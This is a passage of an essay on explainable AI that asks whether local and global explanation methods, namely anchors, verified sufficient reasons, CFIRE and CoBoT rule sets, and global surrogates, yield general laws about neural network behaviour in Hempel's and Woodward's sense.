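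Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their distribution for images is unrealistic. To test which parts of a beagle picture matter, they kept some parts and laid another picture over the rest. The network still classified some bizarre combinations as beagles with over 90 per cent confidence, including dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies. *GANchors* (2019) instead uses a generative model to make altered copies that look more like the training images. Realistic copies are better for predicting how the network will classify ordinary photographs, but the bizarre ones revealed that it can classify an image as a beagle even when the legs are missing.

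Hempel pointed out that statistical laws can support opposite conclusions about the same case. Anchors can too, because two anchors with different answers may apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues note this possibility but consider it unlikely, and they suggest raising the threshold if it happens.

The rules held up on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets, then applied them to test cases not used to find them. The anchors' average precision was between 93.4 and 96.7 per cent. When LIME's linear formulas were applied to every test case, their precision was between 65.7 and 79.6 per cent. But a single anchor covered on average only 1.1 to 16.6 per cent of the test cases, so each one is a law about a small part of the network's behaviour.

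In a study with 26 students, anchors also helped people judge when an explanation applied. The students predicted a model's answers to questions about a picture and could say "I don't know". After one LIME explanation, they attempted 71.5 per cent of the questions on the first picture and got 57.5 per cent of those right. After one anchor, they attempted 31.9 per cent and got 93 per cent of those right.

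Some anchors state unexpected regularities. When one model was asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photograph of a dog, it answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured. By contrast, an anchor for a person whose predicted income was close to the dividing line needed nine conditions on a record with 12 entries, so the rule was sound but applied to very few people.

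An anchor supports only some counterfactuals. It implies that the model's answer would probably have stayed the same if features outside the rule had been different. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an early version of the method, calls this prediction invariance. But an anchor implies nothing about inputs that break the rule, so it does not meet Woodward's requirement that a generalisation also show when the outcome would have been different.

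### Reasons that guarantee the answer

Other methods replace "almost always" with "always". A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values fix the model's answer whatever the other features are. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a definition that amounts to this for a classifier:

for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

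Here x is the input, S is the set of features and Ω is the set of inputs that the claim covers. The whole input always satisfies the definition, so researchers look for a minimal reason, which loses the guarantee if they remove any feature.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe a standard procedure for finding one. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one by one. For the wolf photograph with all three features, it runs as follows:

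1. Free the ears. With snow and thick fur fixed, the score is 0.7 or 0.9, and the answer is "wolf" either way. The ears can stay free.
2. Free the snow as well. With only the fur fixed, the score can fall to 0.1, so the snow has to stay fixed.
3. Free the fur instead. With only the snow fixed, the score can again fall to 0.1, so the fur has to stay fixed too.

The minimal reason is therefore "snow and thick fur". Unlike the anchor, it does not depend on how common each kind of photograph is.

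An answer can also have several minimal reasons. A photograph with neither snow nor thick fur gets "not wolf", and the absence of either one is enough to guarantee that answer. The procedure ends with "no thick fur" if it frees the snow first, and with "no snow" if it frees the fur first. Either feature can be freed by itself, but freeing both would remove the guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues warn generally that two features can be irrelevant individually but critical together.

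One output can have two true reasons, so two people can receive different explanations of it that are both correct. A minimal reason also may not be the shortest one. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example in which two features form a minimal reason even though a third feature is sufficient on its own.

### Proving that a reason is sufficient

A real network has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that has the fixed values but gets a different answer. If the verifier shows that none exists, the reason is sufficient.

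Many networks use only weighted sums and units that replace negative values with zero. Each such unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, and the calculation is linear in both cases. A solver can therefore search the combinations of cases and rule out whole groups at once. The answer is exact, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

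A technique that needs less computation is to calculate the range of values each unit can take. Bassan and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that gives the input (0, 1, 1) a score of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. They fix the second and third features at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One unit in the middle layer computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying the ranges for all units through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 whatever value the first feature takes, and the two fixed features are a sufficient reason for that prediction.

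The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so they can overlap even when the reason is sufficient. In that case the method fails to prove sufficiency. Its explanations can therefore include unnecessary features, but their guarantee is sound. Bassan and colleagues get a similar trade-off by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network whose output range always contains the original's output. Any reason that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the explanation is too long, they enlarge the small network step by step and try again.

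More checks require more computation. The standard procedure needs one for each feature, so an image of 50 by 50 pixels needs 2,500. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compared VeriX, an existing tool of this kind, with a new method that needs only one check but produces a different type of explanation. One of the tests used networks with just two hidden layers of 50 units, a size chosen to reduce the number of runs that timed out. In 2026 Boumazouza and colleagues used range calculations to free many pixels at once and produced the first explanations of this general kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, which sorted the very small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. They describe exact methods as intractable at that scale, and modern language models are far larger.

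To make the problem manageable, recent methods usually let the free features vary only a little. The proved statement then covers images almost the same as the original, for example those in which each free pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. This still includes an enormous number of images that nobody has seen, but to a person, most would look identical to the original.

The fixed features in the wolf example are "snow" and "thick fur", which many photographs share. In an image network, however, they are usually the exact brightness values of particular pixels, and hardly any other photograph will match hundreds of those. The statement is universal in form and exactly true, but almost useless for predicting the network's output on other photographs. A proof about features like snow would be much more useful, but it would need a precise definition of which arrays of pixels show snow.

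### Law or theorem

Anyone who knows the wolf classifier's formula can prove that it outputs "wolf" whenever snow and thick fur are present. One may object that a statement with a proof is a theorem about a function, not a law, because scientists discover laws by observation and those laws could have been different.

As a statement about the function, the rule is a theorem. But if we add the premise that a particular computer runs the function correctly, as with the derivation from the weights, we get a general statement about that computer, which a test could refute. That statement has much the same status as Galileo's law of free fall.

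The theorem can also serve as the law in Hempel's account of explanation, since the theorem and the fact that this photograph has snow and thick fur together entail the answer. It is far more informative than Erasmus and colleagues' derivation from all the weights, because it identifies which features were enough to produce the answer.

A minimal reason partly meets Woodward's demand. If dropping snow from the reason destroys the guarantee, some photograph with thick fur but no snow must get another answer. So minimality proves that the answer can change when the snow is removed, though in other models this might also require changing features outside the reason. This inference works only with an exact verifier, because a method that calculates ranges may keep an unnecessary feature if its ranges are too wide.

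### Rules assembled from many explanations

A single anchor or sufficient reason usually covers few inputs, so a general account of a model has to combine many of them. The simplest approach is to choose which ones to show. Ribeiro and colleagues had already done this for LIME, choosing cases whose explanations together include as many of the important features as possible. For anchors, they choose the set of rules that applies to the most cases. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of the test cases on average, while ten well-chosen ones covered about half. A set of anchors is a set of laws, whereas readers of a set of LIME explanations still have to generalise from particular cases themselves.

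Researchers can also sort explanations into groups and look for a pattern within each. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with maps of the important pixels for an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. In one group, the maps marked a corner of the picture instead of the animal. Many of the horse photographs had come from one source and carried its tag in that corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier answered "horse". The grouping suggested a general statement about the tag, and changing the pictures tested it. (The classifier was of an older type and not a neural network, but the method works for both.)

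Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, automate the step from explanations to rules for tables of data. For each answer that a model gives, their algorithm:

1. uses a method such as LIME to find the important features of each input that gets this answer;
2. finds sets of features that are important together in at least 1 per cent of those inputs;
3. draws the smallest box around the inputs behind each set, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and divides the box if it contains too many inputs with other answers;
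4. chooses a small number of boxes that together cover the inputs.

One network in the tests of CFIRE predicted whether people would give blood. The rule for "yes" was that the last donation was between 1 and 4 months ago and the total given so far was between 1,250 and 8,500 cubic centimetres. The rule for "no" was that the total was between 250 and 4,250. Someone who last gave blood three months ago and has given 2,000 cubic centimetres in total meets both conditions, so the rules cannot both be exact laws. When rules conflict, CFIRE applies the one that has been more accurate.

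Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because networks with similar accuracy can follow different rules. On average, it did better than Anchors on 13 of the datasets when both could use the same number of rules. With no limit on its rules, Anchors did better on eight datasets but needed up to three times as many rules as the algorithm.

Anchors and CFIRE also differ in how far they extrapolate. For the blood donors, one anchor applied to anyone whose last donation was more than about four months ago, with no upper limit. Müller and colleagues doubt that a rule based on observations should extend to infinity, and CFIRE's boxes never go beyond the values in the data. This makes errors less likely, but its rules don't cover unusual inputs, where a law would be most informative.

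### A theory that only has to fit

In a later project, *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues ask what it would mean to have a scientific theory of a model. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism holds that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that they fit what people can observe. On this view, scientists can accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist, and if two theories fit equally well, it is rational to choose the more useful one.

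Müller and colleagues turn this into three requirements. A theory of a model must agree with every answer observed so far, predict new answers well enough for the user's purposes, and be open to revision when it fails. Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds such a theory one input at a time. It runs the model on the input, uses a method such as LIME to pick the most important features, and looks up the boxes it has already drawn for that set of features. If a box with the right answer contains the input, nothing changes. If no box does, CoBoT draws a new one around this input and tries to merge it with a neighbour. If a box with the wrong answer contains the input, CoBoT breaks that box into its individual observations and merges them again without the conflict.

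They tried it on three small networks, each with four hidden layers of 32 units. One estimated the age group of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements. After 1,671 inputs and 328 revisions, the theory consisted of 72 boxes and correctly predicted the network's output for 87 per cent of new inputs. When the explanations came from LIME instead of integrated gradients, and each box could use up to four features instead of two, the theory needed only 13 boxes and reached 98 per cent. It predicted the network's output much more accurately than the network predicted the age group, which it got right only 64 per cent of the time.

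Accuracy depended heavily on the explanation method. For a network that classified breast tumours, LIME gave no feature a positive weight in 56 per cent of cases, and accuracy was about 47 per cent. With integrated gradients, accuracy was as high as 98 per cent. Müller and colleagues regard switching methods as a legitimate practical choice.

Despite the high scores, a person could not use the boxes to predict the model's answer to a new input. CoBoT needs an explanation of that answer to know which boxes apply, so someone has to run the model first. Boxes for different sets of features may also overlap and give different answers. The rules therefore have the form "if the explanation names these features and their values lie in this box, the answer is 'wolf'". They are closer to consistency than to sufficiency, in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense, and they describe how answers and explanations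 go together more than how answers depend on inputs.

Van Fraassen's view relaxes the standard for laws only when they make claims about how the network arrives at its answers. Müller and colleagues treat this process as unobservable, but engineers can record every value inside a network, which physicists cannot do for the inside of an electron. A rule about which inputs get which answers contains nothing unobservable, so if it fits every answer that anyone could observe, it is true.

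### Surrogates for the whole model

A global surrogate, which imitates a complex model everywhere, offers the broadest generalisation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Rudin recommends using simple models for important decisions instead.

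Páez uses this argument against covering-law explanations. Buijsman had suggested to him that a surrogate decision tree could serve as a template, so that entering the features of a particular case would explain the model's answer. Páez replies that this gives up factivity from the start, because surrogates are always false.

Rudin's argument is sound for a surrogate offered as a complete and exact copy of a model too complicated to understand. It does not apply to general statements that leave part of the model's behaviour open. For example, "the classifier never answers 'wolf' without snow" is exactly true, but it could not replace the classifier because it does not specify the answer when there is snow. Sufficient reasons are also true but incomplete. Even a complete description of the answers can be simpler than the calculation that produces them. The rule "wolf if and only if there is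 snow and thick fur" matches every answer the classifier gives without reproducing its scores.

The 90 per cent figure can also be part of a true statistical law, namely that the surrogate and the model agree on 90 per cent of cases of a certain kind. Rudin's worry then becomes Hempel's problem of the reference class. If the disagreements are concentrated among older applicants, for example, the figure is misleading for all of them.

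Rudin's other objection applies even to a surrogate that matches the model's output in every case, which makes it harder to answer. Courts in the United States use a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the surrogate could predict the scores well and still support false counterfactuals, since changing only a person's recorded race would not change the score.

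Accuracy is thus only one of the five tests for a law, and the methods differ at least as much on the others.

| General statement | Scope | Accuracy | Beyond observed cases | Counterfactuals | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Inputs that meet the rule | Very probably at least τ | Yes, for inputs like the sampled copies | Partly | May fail if the mix of inputs changes |
| Sufficient reason, other features unrestricted | All inputs with the fixed values | Exact | Yes | Partly | Until retraining |
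| Sufficient reason, small changes only | Near-copies of one input | Exact | Yes, but not far | Partly | Until retraining |
| CFIRE rule | Inputs inside a box | Measured on test data | Yes, between observed values | Not tested | May fail if the mix of inputs changes |
| CoBoT rule | Inputs inside a box with a matching explanation | Measured on test data | Yes, once the model has run | Not tested | CoBoT revises it after errors |
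| Global surrogate | All inputs | Approximate | Yes | Only if it relies on what the model relies on | May fail if the mix of inputs changes |

### Surrogates as idealised models

One philosophical defence of surrogates accepts that they are false but denies that this matters much. Scientists often learn from models that are deliberately inaccurate. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never attracted one another. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. These falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors can be ignored, and highlight one pattern among many.

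According to this defence, LIME and similar methods do the same for neural networks. A linear surrogate is simple and gives unimportant features a weight of zero, much as the gas law ignores the forces between molecules. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones people can make. So a surrogate can give real understanding even though it works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Páez similarly holds that global surrogates are "true enough" for understanding.

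The comparison is fair when users know where the surrogate fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, and they can use van der Waals's more accurate equation for those conditions. They also know that the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, so the omission doesn't mislead them. Someone who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it fails or what it leaves out. Garreau and von Luxburg's model, 10x₁ − 10x₂, depends equally on both columns, yet LIME can give x₂ a weight of zero. The user cannot tell from the explanation whether that zero is a harmless simplification or a mistake.

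Under this defence, people should judge surrogates as they judge other scientific models, by how well they fit and predict, and many current uses may fall short. The defence concerns understanding rather than truth, so a surrogate could meet its standard without supplying the true law that Hempel requires. Woodward's standard is easier to meet because it allows for approximate truth within a limited range. The ideal gas law meets it, and a surrogate would too if someone changed the features the surrogate names, reran the network and found the range of inputs over which the surrogate's predictions held.
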